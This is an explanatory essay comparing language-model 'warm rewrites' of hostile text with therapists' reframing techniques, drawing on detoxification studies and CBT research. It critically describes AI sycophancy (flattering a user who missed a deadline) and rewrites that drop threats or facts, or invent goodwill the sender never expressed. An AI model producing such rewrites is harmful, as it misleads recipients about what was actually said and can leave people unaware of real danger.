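# Turning abusive speech into warm speech: what therapy research says about AI reframing and what people can take in

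## How a language model turns hostile words into warm ones

Text style transfer means rewriting a passage to change its style while keeping its meaning. Researchers use it to make writing more formal, simpler or more polite, and they call it detoxification when the aim is to remove abuse. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do this within seconds when a user pastes in an insulting message and asks for a kinder version. Apple and Microsoft have built tone buttons into the writing tools on their computers.

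A warm rewrite is a kind version of hostile text that a model produces, whether or not the meaning changes on the way. It resembles something therapists do with their clients. Reframing means giving the same facts a different meaning, so that a person responds to them differently. The resemblance invites a hope that a model could do for an abusive message, or for a person's abuse of themselves, what a good therapist does for a client's bleak account of events. That hope depends on three premises:

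1. The rewrite keeps what matters in the original.
2. The reader takes it in.
3. Taking it in does the reader good.

A reader can be unmoved by a faithful rewrite or accept a false one. If a false rewrite convinces someone that a threatening ex-partner means well, that person may be in more danger than before.

Uptake here means that the reader accepts the new meaning as true of their own situation and still holds it later. This is stricter than the everyday sense of "taking it in", because feeling better for a moment is not enough. If someone reads "you did your best", brightens, and is calling themselves worthless again an hour later, there was no uptake. There was also none if they agree that the kind sentence is true of people in general but privately make an exception of themselves. A mood rating collected right after reading therefore cannot establish uptake, however good the rating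 is.

### The prompt, the output and the scores

People usually get a warm rewrite by giving the model a prompt, which is a set of written instructions, along with the hostile text. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) includes a complete prompt. Zhang, Jiang and Zou built it to clean up a model's own toxic output, but the wording would also work for messages between people.

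The prompt begins with an instruction to remove offensive content "while preserving the core meaning in a respectful way". It then gives three examples of hostile sentences paired with approved rewrites, so that the model can pick up the pattern. In one, "That idea is dumb and won't work" becomes "That idea might need some refinement to be more effective". The text to rewrite comes next, followed by guidelines that the output should keep the core message, use positive and inclusive language, and be a sentence that "focuses on growth and potential rather than criticism".

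Those guidelines pull against each other. If the core message is a criticism, the model cannot both keep it and avoid criticising.

The model then generates a new sentence, one word or piece of a word at a time, rather than deleting the hostile words and keeping the rest. The original influences the output, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that any particular fact from it will appear in the rewrite.

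Some developers train a model to reword hostile text instead of relying on a prompt. In *Polite with AI*, an article from the L3S research centre in Hanover, Timon Ziegenbein describes training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The reward has two parts, one for an appropriate tone and one for keeping the content of the argument.

Somebody still has to check the results, and with thousands of rewrites the checking is usually automatic. Zhang and colleagues use three scores:

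- Non-toxicity (STA) is the share of rewrites that a classifier labels non-toxic.
- Similarity (SIM) is meant to capture preserved meaning. Software converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the two lists *a* and *b* by their cosine, (a · b) / (|a| |b|). A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that the texts look unrelated.
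- Fluency (FL) is a classifier's estimate of whether the sentence is acceptable English.

Zhang and colleagues combine similarity (SIM), non-toxicity (STA) and fluency (FL) into one score, J = (SIM × STA × FL)^(1/3). They compare the model's rewrites with ParaDetox, a collection of sentences that people detoxified with minimal edits. ParaDetox scored 0.93 on similarity and 0.77 on fluency. The model's full-sentence rewrites, which were of a different set of hostile statements, scored 0.79 on similarity, 0.99 on fluency and 1.00 on non-toxicity. Their combined score was 0.77, against 0.70 for ParaDetox. (These combined scores match the product of the three scores without the cube root, but the ranking is the same either way.) Zhang and colleagues say they deliberately accepted lower similarity in favour of natural prose. That may be reasonable for their purpose, but it means a rewrite can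 score higher overall by trading some meaning for fluency, which is a problem when somebody has to act on the message.

### One message, two rewrites

An invented example makes the losses easier to see. Two separated parents share the care of their son, and one evening the mother texts the father:

> You're a pathetic excuse for a father. Ben came home without his inhaler. Do this again and I'm taking you to court.

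The text holds an insult, a fact and a threat. A neutral rewrite might read:

> Ben came home without his inhaler. If it happens again, I will take you to court.

And a warm one:

> I know how much you love Ben, and handovers are hectic for both of us. Could we find a way to keep his inhaler with him? I'd much rather we sorted this out together.

| Part of the original | Neutral rewrite | Warm rewrite |
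|---|---|---|
| The insult | Gone, along with the sign of how angry she is | Gone, with a compliment in its place |
| The forgotten inhaler | Still there | Now a general wish; the father cannot tell that Ben lacks it tonight |
| The threat of court | Still there | Gone, with an offer to cooperate in its place |
| New material | None | Sympathy that she never expressed |

The neutral version hides her contempt from the father. That is usually better for him, but if he is keeping a record of how she speaks to him, perhaps for that same court, he loses evidence. The warm version leaves out more, so he has no reason to drive the inhaler over that evening, and if a solicitor's letter arrives next month, it will surprise him.

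A model can make a message warmer without dropping the facts. For example, "I know handovers are hectic. Ben came home without his inhaler, and if it happens again I will take you to court" keeps both the missing inhaler and the threat. But the mother did not write the first sentence. Her text contained no goodwill, so a model that has to produce a warm version must make some up, and the father will read it as hers.

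### Whose words the model rewrites

How much this matters depends on whose words they are and who reads the result.

**Another person's message to the user.** Here the father has set his phone to soften whatever the mother sends. Commercial message and voice filters work this way, and Hasan, Soumik and Shahid (2026) propose a version for social networks in *From Notepad AI to Social Media*. A filter picks out harmful comments, a model rewrites them, and the user sees only the softened text with a notice that software has changed it. The reader cannot compare the rewrite with the original, so if the model has removed the threat, he does not know there was one. The sender still believes she has given a warning. The L3S article also raises the question of whether a platform may rephrase people's words without their consent.

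The tool can also rewrite a message the user is sending to someone else. Suppose the mother runs her own draft through it before sending it to the father. She sees both versions and can put the threat back if she meant it. Consent is hardly an issue, because she chose to use the tool. The remaining problem is that the father may take the new friendliness as sincere and respond to it, and she will then have to keep up a friendliness she did not feel.

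When a user attacks themselves, as in "I'm a complete failure for missing that deadline," the writer, target and reader are the same person, who knows what happened and remembers the original wording. A politer phrasing of the same judgment wouldn't help. The model should keep the fact that the user missed the deadline but change the conclusion that they are a failure. That makes the task reframing rather than style transfer, and close to cognitive restructuring, the therapy procedure in which a client finds, tests and revises a distressing thought.

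A model can still get the rewrite wrong by making it warm but leaving out the facts. "You're brilliant, and deadlines are only numbers!" ignores the missed deadline and leans towards sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A better rewrite would be "I missed this deadline and I need to tell my manager. One missed deadline doesn't make me a complete failure." This version admits the missed deadline and disputes only the harsh judgment of the person as a whole.

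*Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction* (2023) makes a similar distinction between balanced and overly positive replies. In its example, a person loses a hackathon, a programming contest, and concludes "I'll never become a successful programmer". The reply "I'm going to win every hackathon from now on" is overly positive and likely to end in disappointment, while "I may or may not succeed, but I'll keep trying" is balanced. *Crisp* (2025), which covers supportive dialogues that run over several turns, distinguishes rational reframes, which rest on evidence against the thought, from irrational ones, which rest on unrealistic assumptions.

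That standard is hard to meet when the model has no information about the person. *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction* (2023) includes a reframe for someone who writes "I'm worthless. I haven't done anything valuable in my life." In the reframe, the person resolves to focus on "the things I have accomplished". The person probably has some accomplishments, but hasn't told the model about any and has just denied having them. A simpler version, intended to appeal to adolescents, includes the line "I'm still awesome and can do awesome things", which is easier to read but no easier to believe.

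### When a change of meaning passes for a change of tone

*Inducing Positive Perspectives with Text Reframing* (2022) distinguishes its reframing method from replacing negative words with their opposites and from adding positive language without grounds. Yet one of its examples loses most of the exhaustion in the original when a person who has "completely worked myself to the bone this week" becomes a person who has had "a long week" and can now relax.

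Another of the worked examples that Zhang and colleagues give their model goes further, turning "He is weak and can't handle anything" into "He is working on building his resilience and managing challenges". The rewrite removes the rudeness, but it also replaces the claim that the man cannot cope with a new claim that he is making an effort to, which may be false. A manager deciding whether to give him a difficult job would draw different conclusions from the two sentences. The model is instructed to copy this pattern, under the heading of preserving the core meaning.

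Apple's writing tools supply examples from a product in ordinary use. Soumik, Hasan and Shahid (2025), in *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy*, took short sentences from two public datasets and ran them by hand through four of the tools, including one named Friendly. Some of the Friendly results are harmless. Others are not:

- "I can't believe your stupidity", from someone asking why the other person had not opened a box, became an observation that the box "was left unopened" and a polite request to open it. The accusation disappeared, and so did the question.
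- "I hate her guts", about a neighbour, became "I'm not sure I'm going to get along with our new neighbor". A settled hatred turned into a doubt about the future.
- A writer who wanted to put in a sarcastic "Great" got "Oh, that's wonderful".
- "He was definitely following me!", from someone asking why they could not call the police, became a wish to report "a possible incident".
- "He followed me home all the way!" gained the words "like a loyal dog!"

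The last two are frightening if one imagines them arriving on a friend's phone. But Soumik and colleagues wanted to know whether the tools could hide a writer's emotions from software that tries to infer them, so for them a classifier that missed the fear was a success. On the fearful sentences from one dataset, a classifier based on BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, was right about 86% of the time with the originals and 40% with the Friendly versions. For a person trying to get help, the same drop means that the message conveys their fear less clearly.

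Ziegenbein says in the L3S article that rewriting hostile arguments requires changing their content, with material added or removed across the whole text. Even a better tool, then, may not be able to change the tone and leave the meaning alone. The researchers suggest that removing very short or very hostile arguments may make more sense than rewriting them. Some messages contain little besides the insult, so a warm version has nothing to preserve and is in effect a different message under the same sender's name.

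### What Chandra and Choi measured

*Abusive text transformation using LLMs* (Chandra and Choi, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of models on this task. Chandra and Choi asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's small Llama 3 8B to make abusive tweets polite and respectful while "maintaining the overall meaning and context as much as possible", using the same prompt for each. They call the Llama model Groq, which is the name of the company whose hardware it ran on. They used 400 tweets, 100 from each of four categories: discrimination, racism, religion and explicit material. GPT-4o produced a rewrite for 396 tweets and Llama for 371. In an earlier trial on 500 abusive reviews, success rates were much lower, averaging 53% for Gemini and 18% for Llama. Chandra and Choi attribute that gap partly to their having switched off Gemini's safety filters.

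The tone classifier sorts tweets into categories such as "annoyed", "joking" and "optimistic". Before rewriting, "annoyed" was by far the most common label. Afterwards it fell steeply for all four models and "optimistic" rose steeply, most of all for Llama. Chandra and Choi count this as good performance, though they also aimed to keep the sentiment at a similar level to the originals. Removing the swear words from a complaint can do that, but turning an annoyed tweet into an optimistic one does not.

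They measured how much meaning the rewrites kept by the cosine similarity of embeddings. Average similarity to the original was 0.51 for Llama and 0.58 for each of the other three models. These averages are hard to interpret on their own because there is no agreed threshold for "same meaning". A more informative figure is the 0.82 similarity between GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's rewrites, which is much higher than either model's similarity to the original tweets. This suggests that the two models share a polite register that loses part of what the tweets said.

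Individual rewrites show this. One tweet, which is cut off in the dataset, complained about "fake refugees" from the Balkans and Africa. Llama rewrote it as a call to acknowledge the struggles of refugees who are "still deserving of empathy and support". GPT-4o rewrote it as a question about why these refugees had not "been considered". The original sentiment isn't worth preserving, but anyone who relied on either rewrite would be wrong about what the author thinks, and Llama's version would lead them to believe the author sympathized with refugees.

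Chandra and Choi first checked for leftover abuse with HateBERT, a classifier trained on text from banned Reddit forums, but it flagged every tweet as hateful. They searched for words from lists of abusive terms instead, and by that count the abuse dropped sharply. However, a word list cannot catch an insult that uses none of the listed words. In the review trial, someone had told another user that they had never opened a history book, and added a slur. Gemini's rewrite excused the user's ignorance because of their "limited intellectual abilities". Llama's rewrite removed the insult, but it also changed the target, so the writer now suggested a refresher course for themselves.

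Chandra and Choi acknowledge that many of the tweets were fragments and that the models have difficulty with sarcasm, slang and emoji. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may well stray less from the original, but the scores would have the same limits with any model. A sentiment score rises whether the optimism came from the writer or from the software. A similarity score is one number for the whole text, so it cannot show that the missing part was the inhaler. Hasan and colleagues state that their rewrites preserved the meaning, but they did not measure this. The rewrites changed the emotion label on 57% to 76% of texts, depending on the style and the dataset. Those labels may be unreliable, since the classifier had marked 6,166 of the 15,383 posts in one hate-speech dataset as joyful before any rewriting.

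All of these scores test only loosely whether the rewrite keeps what matters. They don't measure whether the recipient takes the message in. Software calculates them from the text alone, so the mother's warm message would get the same scores whether the father believed it or laughed at it.

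## What therapists do when they reframe

Since the late 1950s, therapists have tried to change the meaning of bleak and hostile statements, mostly in one of two ways. In cognitive restructuring, clients test their own thoughts, which suits the person who calls themselves a complete failure over a missed deadline. In family and strategic therapy, the therapist proposes the new meaning, often for something one family member has just said about another. The mother's angry text about the inhaler is closer to what family therapists hear.

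### The thought record

The American psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed cognitive therapy in the 1960s and 1970s, chiefly to treat depression. He believed that people's feelings and behaviour depend mostly on how they interpret themselves, the world and their future, so a depressed person can get better by learning to interpret these differently. It is now usually called cognitive behavioural therapy, or CBT, because therapists combine it with behavioural methods such as planning rewarding activities.

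When therapists reframe, they work with automatic thoughts, which come to mind unbidden and feel like fact. According to *The Synergistic Process of Improvement in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Major Depression* (Malkomsen, Røssberg and colleagues, 2021), patients in Beck's therapy learn to keep track of these thoughts, examine the evidence for and against them, and replace distorted ones with more realistic interpretations. They also learn to see how thoughts, feelings and behaviour connect, and to change the underlying beliefs that cause them trouble.

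Many therapists teach this with a thought record, a form that takes the client through the steps in order. Suppose that Ruth, an invented client, is the person who missed the deadline. Her record might look like this:

| Step | What Ruth writes |
|---|---|
| Situation | Monday, 9.15. My manager emails to ask where Friday's report is. |
| Automatic thought | "I'm a complete failure." I believe this 90%. |
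| Emotion | Shame, 85%. |
| Evidence for | The report is late. I knew on Wednesday that it would be, and I told nobody. I missed another deadline in March. |
| Evidence against | I met my other ten deadlines this year. I lost two days last week covering for a colleague who was ill. My manager gave me a bigger project last month. |
| Alternative thought | "I missed this deadline, and I should have warned my manager on Wednesday. I meet most of my deadlines, so I'm not a complete failure." I believe this 75%. |
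| New rating | "I'm a complete failure": 35%. Shame: 50%. |

Ruth gives separate percentages for how strongly she believes the old thought and the new one, because a person can find the new one reasonable and still believe the old one. More than half of her shame remains at the end, which seems about right, since she did keep quiet about a late report for two days.

A warm rewrite would most likely leave out the column of evidence for the thought. But Ruth made her most useful discovery in that column. She wrote that she had told nobody, which gave her something to do differently next time.

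The form doesn't guarantee a comforting answer either. If Ruth had missed nine deadlines out of twelve, an honest alternative would be "I'm missing most of my deadlines and I need help with planning my work." The therapist would then stop testing the thought and start helping her plan.

A belief rating comes closer to measuring uptake than a mood rating, because Ruth is rating what she thinks is true of herself. But she gives it in the same session, to a therapist who has been trying to help her, and she may want to be encouraging. A careful therapist asks for the rating again the following week, ideally after something else has gone wrong.

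### Why the therapist asks questions

Ruth fills in the record herself. Her therapist helps mainly by Socratic questioning, which means asking questions that clients can answer from their own knowledge and letting them draw the conclusion. The therapist might ask what her manager's email actually said, or whether she would call a colleague a complete failure for missing two deadlines in a year.

The therapist asks partly because they have never met the manager and don't know about the sick colleague until Ruth mentions it. If the therapist said that the manager surely valued her, they would be guessing, and Ruth would know it. A list of ten deadlines that Ruth compiled herself is also harder for her to dismiss than a compliment, which she could see as part of the therapist's job.

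Clients may also take questions as a form of care. Malkomsen and colleagues interviewed ten depressed patients in Oslo after CBT of up to 19 sessions. All ten thought a good relationship with the therapist was important, but they disagreed about what made one good. One man felt understood because his therapist "asked and dug around when he was uncertain". Another patient liked that hers was calm and open without feeling sorry for her: "I don't go to therapy to get pity." Ten interviews can't show that the questions made anyone better, and nine of the ten patients had completed treatment. But the interviews suggest a therapist can come across as caring without saying anything especially kind.

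A therapist can question a client's conclusion while accepting the feeling that came with it. Wang and Yin (2023), in *A new understanding of the cognitive reappraisal technique*, retell a textbook case in which a client called Lisa was not invited to a party for a pregnant friend. Lisa concluded that she was unpopular, since she assumed that a real friend would invite her to every important occasion. The therapist helped her see that her disappointment was reasonable and that the friend might have had to put her extended family first.

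The therapist validated Lisa's disappointment. Validation means telling a person that their feeling is understandable, without judging whether their interpretation is right. Endorsing Lisa's interpretation would have meant agreeing that the friend didn't like her. The therapist hadn't seen the guest list, so the explanation about the extended family was also a guess, but Lisa could check it by suggesting lunch and seeing how the friend responded.

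Wang and Yin call what Lisa did "reappraisal," the psychologist's term for changing an emotion by changing how one interprets its cause. They distinguish it from positive thinking because the new interpretation must be one the person can realistically accept. People often struggle to find such an interpretation alone. In laboratory research that Wang and Yin cite, a third of participants felt worse after attempting reappraisal than when they reacted naturally. In a study of daily life, nearly half of those who tried it on an unpleasant event rated themselves slightly successful at best.

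### A new frame for the same facts

The word "reframing" comes from another group of therapists, who cared less about whether a thought was accurate. *Seeing Things in a New Light* (Mattila, 2001) traces it to the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto, California, where Don Jackson and John Weakland were using it in print by 1961. They admired the psychiatrist and hypnotist Milton Erickson, who was good at finding the positive side of a complaint. If a patient said that he always tried and always failed, Erickson would remark on the patient's determination.

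Paul Watzlawick, John Weakland and Richard Fisch gave the standard definition of reframing in their 1974 book *Change*. They wrote that to reframe is to change the conceptual or emotional setting in which a person experiences a situation. The new frame has to fit the "facts" at least as well as the old one, and it changes the situation's entire meaning.

They explained this by noting that one thing can belong to several classes. A red wooden cube is a red object, a cube and a toy. A missed deadline can likewise be a failure or a sign that someone has too much work. On this definition, the mother's warm message to the father is not a reframe. It leaves out the fact that Ben has no inhaler, so the new frame fits the situation worse than the old one did.

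Their best-known illustration is Tom Sawyer, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who has to whitewash a fence on a Saturday while his friends go swimming. One of them mocks him for having to work. Tom asks whether a boy gets a chance to whitewash a fence every day, and soon his friends are paying him for a turn and doing his chore for him. The fence and the brush are the same as before, but the boys fully accept the new meaning. Under their definition, a reframe can therefore fit the facts and convince its audience while mainly benefiting the person who offers it.

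The definition puts "facts" in quotation marks, and Weakland and his Palo Alto colleagues elsewhere described their aim as "simply the useful relabeling of behavior". Taken far enough, this aim produces frames that nothing could contradict. In a passage that Mattila quotes, Watzlawick and colleagues praise the hypnotist who can present whatever the subject does as a success. For this hypnotist, a rising hand proves that the subject is going into a trance. If the hand stays heavy, the subject must be even more deeply relaxed, and if he laughs, he has kept his sense of humour even in a trance. This may well help someone relax, but the frame doesn't depend on what the subject does, whereas Ruth would have written something different if there had been nine missed deadlines.

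Family therapists in Milan, led by Mara Selvini Palazzoli, developed a related technique called positive connotation. The therapist attributes a good purpose to everyone's behaviour, including the symptom that brought the family in. A therapist might tell parents that their son refuses to leave the house to keep them from being lonely.

Strategic therapists have also relabelled a jealous husband as a loving one so that his wife would respond to him differently. That could help if he only sulks when she goes out. But if he also reads her messages and keeps her from her friends, "loving" is less accurate than "jealous", and accepting the new label could put her at risk.

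A reframe does not have to be kind. Mattila quotes the family therapist Jay Haley on redefining an act so that it becomes less acceptable to the client. For example, if a client thinks of a habit as a show of independence, the therapist can describe it as something the client does for the therapist's sake, and the client may then prefer to give it up. A model instructed to produce warm text will therefore offer only some of the reframes a therapist might use.

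It is less clear how a therapist should choose among possible frames. *Teaching Reframes in a Master's Level Marriage and Family Therapist Program* (2017) describes the technique as widely used, but apparently without explicit and comprehensive guidelines for constructing a reframe. Mattila, adapting research on teaching with analogies, advises therapists to begin with the client's own view and language. He also advises them to explore where the new view doesn't fit, since this may reveal how the client sees things.

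### Restating anger as worry

The family therapy technique that most resembles a warm rewrite is the relational reframe, in which a therapist restates a hostile remark as hurt or concern. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse gives a script for it in a manual on brief strategic family therapy, a treatment for families in which an adolescent uses drugs. In the script, a parent is furious with a son, who takes the fury as rejection. The counsellor tells the parent, "I can see how terribly worried you are about your son," and adds that this worry explains the frustration. Most parents, according to the manual, will agree that they are very worried. When the son hears his parent agree, he may feel less rejected.

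A reframe needs the parent's agreement, because the worry is the counsellor's guess until the parent confirms it. A therapist with Ben's parents in the room might say to the mother, "It frightened you when he came home without his inhaler." She could accept or correct that in front of the father, who would still learn about the inhaler. A message filter on the father's phone would give her no chance to correct its guess.

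The institute ranks reframing among the safest interventions in the treatment and encourages beginners to use it abundantly, reasoning that they will seldom lose the family's trust by doing so. This judgment comes from clinical practice, and clients who feel pressed to accept a reframe might dispute it. The manual recommends reframing early partly because Michael Robbins and colleagues linked negativity in family sessions to dropping out, and to poorer results among families who stayed. The link does not prove that softening the negativity would keep people in treatment, because the families who fight most may have other reasons to leave.

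The manual also has a technique for parents hardened by bitter experience. The counsellor asks the parent to remember the child's birth, then points out to the child how much love shows on the parent's face. This moment is useful mainly as a way to start changing how the two treat each other. The institute warns that such feelings do not last long, so the counsellor has to move on to that change quickly.

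Functional family therapy, a treatment for adolescents in trouble with the law, follows a similar order. Thomas Sexton and James Alexander describe it in a bulletin for the US Office of Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention (2000). Therapists use reframing in the first phase to reduce blame and give the family some hope. They then teach skills such as communication and conflict management, and finally help the family apply what it has learned to other situations. Sexton and Alexander report 20% to 60% fewer rearrests than with no treatment, other family therapies or ordinary juvenile court services, though Alexander helped to develop the treatment. The figures are for the whole programme, so they can't be used to work out how much the reframing contributed.

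### How family members react

*Anatomy of the Relational Reframe in Attachment‐Based Family Therapy* (Santens, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Robbins and colleagues of how adolescents responded to what therapists said. Only reframes of the adolescent's negative behaviour drew positive responses. This is encouraging for the technique, but when a therapist describes an adolescent's rudeness as pain, the adolescent has an obvious reason to respond well, whether or not they believe it.

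*The relational reframe and parents' problem constructions in attachment-based family therapy* (Moran, Diamond and Diamond, 2005) examined five early sessions with the families of depressed adolescents. After a relational reframe, parents described the problem in terms of relationships in at least two of their next six speaking turns. There was only partial evidence that the reframe had moved them away from blaming something in the child. Six speaking turns is a short time, and the parents may have been borrowing the therapist's vocabulary, as people often do during a conversation.

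Santens and colleagues did a larger study, using recordings of first sessions with 47 families, each with a depressed or suicidal adolescent aged 12 to 18. About 40 minutes in, the therapist asks the adolescent why they don't turn to their parents when they feel so bad. The conversation moves from the adolescent's behaviour to what has damaged trust in the family, and from anger towards sadness and longing. The therapist then proposes that the family work on its relationships instead of on fixing the adolescent. Trained students rated how far each person engaged with the reframe and how far they accepted the proposal.

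Parents who engaged more with the reframe also accepted the proposal more readily, with a correlation of 0.50 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Among adolescents the correlation was 0.25, which was not statistically significant. Some adolescents accepted the proposal without much engagement, while others engaged in the emotional conversation but hesitated over the proposal. So a tearful, apparently successful moment was a poor guide to what an adolescent would agree to a few minutes later.

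Parents were more willing when the adolescent had engaged (0.47). This fits the idea that parents soften when they see their child become vulnerable, but every family received the reframe, so there was no comparison group to test it against.

Adolescents who reported more conflict at home were less likely to accept the plan (−0.42), although Santens and colleagues reassure therapists that family conflict did not inhibit engagement. High-conflict homes presumably have the most hostile remarks to reframe. Adolescents with a dismissing attachment style, a habit of turning attention away from hurt and from the need for other people, were also less likely to accept the plan (−0.45).

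A reframe that pleases one listener can offend another. In the review *Client Perspectives of Family Therapy*, some families found that reframing helped them see their difficulties differently. But some family members thought that therapists sided with the young person and blamed the parent, and they trusted the therapist less as a result. If a therapist tells a father that his daughter's shouting is really pain, he may reasonably wonder whether the therapist thinks he caused it.

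### Does the change in thinking do the work?

Restructuring has much more outcome research behind it. *50 years of rational‐emotive and cognitive‐behavioral therapy* (David, Cotet and colleagues, 2017) combined trials of rational emotive behaviour therapy, which Albert Ellis introduced in the 1950s and which became, with Beck's method, a foundation of CBT. Ellis's version focuses more on evaluations than on factual inferences. If Ruth thought "I'm going to lose my job", a therapist following Beck might ask how likely that was, while one following Ellis would be more interested in whether losing the job would make her worthless.

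David and colleagues found an average benefit of d = 0.58 across 77 comparisons with other treatments or control conditions. *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.58 means the average person in the therapy did better than about 72% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.54 on depression and 0.70 on the irrational beliefs the therapy targets. Results varied a good deal between studies. The benefit was larger in randomised trials (0.69) than in the other studies (0.39), so weak designs don't seem to explain the benefit.

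These figures show that the therapy changes beliefs and that people feel better, but not that the change in beliefs is why they feel better. Their depression could lift first and make their thinking less bleak, or a trusted therapist could improve both mood and beliefs. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to measure beliefs and symptoms repeatedly and check whether beliefs change first and whether that change accounts for the benefit. David and colleagues say clinical studies have rarely done this, and they did not test this directly themselves.

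Many meta-analyses conclude that different psychotherapies for depression work about equally well, as Hetrick, Berk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cognitive-behavioural therapy skill acquisition*. If therapies in which clients never test their thoughts work as well as those in which they do, thought-testing can't be necessary for recovery, though it might still be how the people who learn it get better.

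Hetrick and colleagues looked for signs of that in data from an Australian trial. The trial included 153 people aged 15 to 25 with major depression, who were offered weekly CBT for up to 12 weeks along with either the antidepressant fluoxetine or a placebo. Participants rated their own restructuring skill at the start and at weeks 4, 8 and 12. A statistical model then sorted them into three groups by how the ratings developed:

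| Restructuring skill | Share of participants | Average at start | Average at week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, stable | 40.3% | 18.2 | 18.5 |
| Moderate, improving | 43.9% | 24.4 | 28.6 |
| High, improving | 15.7% | 30.0 | 41.7 |

Two in five people began with little skill and gained almost none, even though the treatment included lessons in identifying automatic thoughts and working with unhelpful ones. The people who gained most had rated themselves highly before they started. Depression fell during the trial, with no significant difference between the three groups. Compared with the low group, the moderate group averaged about 1 point lower on a 60-point depression scale, and the high group about 1.5 points higher.

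The results may mean that young people can recover without learning to restructure their thoughts. Hetrick and colleagues suggest that other things may matter more, such as the working alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. That is plausible, but the study did not measure the alliance. Everyone was offered CBT, so some of the improvement might have happened without it. Participants rated their own skills, and depressed people may underrate these as they do other things about themselves. The high group was small, and the published results give one overall difference per group instead of a separate rate of recovery for each.

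Other findings favour restructuring more. Hetrick and colleagues cite adult studies that link these skills to falling symptoms and a lower risk of relapse. They also cite an experiment that varied the order of the parts of CBT for 282 people aged 10 to 20. Depression may have fallen faster when restructuring came early. There is strong evidence that the treatment helps, but much weaker evidence that it does so by changing thoughts.

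It is unclear whether AI rewriting would help the young people who did not improve at producing alternative thoughts. A tool could supply the thoughts they have trouble producing, but they recovered about as well as everyone else without that ability.

### What a one-step rewrite lacks

A tone button or a single prompt produces a kinder sentence and stops there. A therapist can draw on several things that this leaves out:

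- **Knowledge of the facts.** Ruth's therapist can find out about the ten deadlines she met. A model that sees only her one sentence can't.
- **Timing.** The therapist can wait until Ruth has finished describing her morning, and can leave the thought alone that day if she is too upset to examine it.
- **The client's own reasoning.** Ruth arrives at the alternative thought herself, so she knows what it rests on and can repeat the process when the next deadline slips.
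- **The chance to withdraw.** If a reframe is wrong, the client can object, and the therapist can drop it and try another.

A model in a longer conversation could ask for the facts and respond to objections, so some of these gaps come from the tool's design.

In *From Conflict to Alliance* (Psychotherapy Networker, 2011), Sexton shows how much difference a second attempt can make. A 15-year-old he calls Sarah had been arrested in a car with teenagers who had robbed a shop, and her adoptive parents were thinking of sending her to a residential centre. Sexton asked the three of them what happened between them that left them so discouraged. Sarah said it was a stupid question, and he agreed. Then he suggested that Sarah's apparent anger was really a fear of losing her parents, and that their anger came from a fear that they couldn't protect her.

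That did not settle the matter, and Sexton offered several more reframes in the same session. Eventually Sarah began to cry and said she had lost her biological parents and was not going to lose anyone else, which supported his guess about her fear.

At the third session her mother revealed that Sarah had a history of self-harm and several psychiatric diagnoses. Sexton wondered whether he had gone too fast. He kept his approach and presented the mother's alarm as an old fear that was contributing to the family's fights. He may have been right, but a therapist who had grown too comfortable with his frame to give it up would have done the same. In a commentary printed with the case, the therapist Martha Straus asks why the self-harm should be the mother's issue and not also the father's. Six months later Sarah had one minor arrest for breaking a curfew, and her parents had stopped threatening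 to send her away.

Straus doubts that the reframes deserve most of the credit. She cites research in which technique explains only about 1% of the differences in how well clients do, and she gives more credit to Sexton's close attention to the family and his belief that they could change. Sexton replies that he can work creatively only because he has a tested model to follow. If Straus is even roughly right, a program that reproduces Sexton's sentence about fear and anger copies the least important part of the session.

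## Why a reframe can feel like a dismissal

When Sarah told Sexton that his question was stupid, he agreed with her and tried something else. Another therapist might have asked it again. A client who rejects a reframe but keeps hearing it may conclude that the therapist thinks their feelings are mistaken or overblown. Treating a person's feelings as wrong, excessive or unimportant is called invalidation. A therapist can invalidate a client in a gentle voice and with good intentions, so a warm rewrite could probably be invalidating too.

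### The woman who saw her husband

Castonguay, Goldfried and colleagues (1996), in *Predicting the Effect of Cognitive Therapy for Depression*, examined which parts of cognitive therapy predict recovery. They studied 30 clients with major depression who had completed about 12 weeks of treatment, half of them also taking the antidepressant imipramine. The four therapists had each practised for at least eight years but had learned cognitive therapy for the trial.

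For each client, the researchers picked one session at random from the fourth to the seventh and took ten minutes from its beginning, middle and end. Three trained coders read the transcripts and marked each turn in which the therapist pointed out how one part of the client's life affected another, as in "When you think of yourself as a failure, you become depressed." A turn counted if at least two coders marked it. The code also covered links that began with an action, such as telling a client that passing a test had made them feel better, so it only roughly measures how much a therapist focused on distorted thoughts. Other raters scored the working alliance and how fully the clients engaged with their own feelings.

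Clients whose therapists made more of these links were more depressed at the end of treatment, as rated by an interviewer on the Hamilton scale. The partial correlation was 0.44 after adjusting for how depressed the clients were at the start and whether they took medication. A better alliance was associated with less depression on the same scale (−0.59).

That was awkward for cognitive therapy, since showing clients how their thoughts affect their mood is central to the treatment. The researchers went back to the 15 sessions with the most links to find out why. Nine had a below-average alliance. In eight of those, the therapist kept explaining that the client's thoughts were causing the distress, while the client disagreed or was reluctant to work on the thoughts.

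One of these clients had seen her husband driving with another woman. She was very upset and said she needed to talk about her pain. The therapist tried to fit her experience into the model, in which situations lead to thoughts and thoughts lead to emotions, and focused on her thoughts about her husband's unfaithfulness as the cause of her sadness and rage. She replied that her thoughts and feelings were justified, refused to do the exercise and kept trying to talk about what had happened, but each time the therapist went back to the model.

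The therapist treated her conclusion about her husband as a distortion when it was still quite possibly true. She may have been wrong, since the passenger could have been a colleague, and a good therapist might have helped her find that out. But if her husband was having an affair, she was sad about her marriage, and a more balanced thought would not have changed that. Most of the problems in the low-alliance sessions were likewise real and very painful troubles with other people.

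In two of the eight sessions, the client's hostility or difficulty in talking became the topic. The therapists attributed this, too, to distorted thoughts, such as unwarranted distrust of the therapist. They were following Beck's manual, which recommended handling opposition to the treatment this way. With this approach, therapists never have to take a client's objection seriously, because they can treat any objection as another distorted thought.

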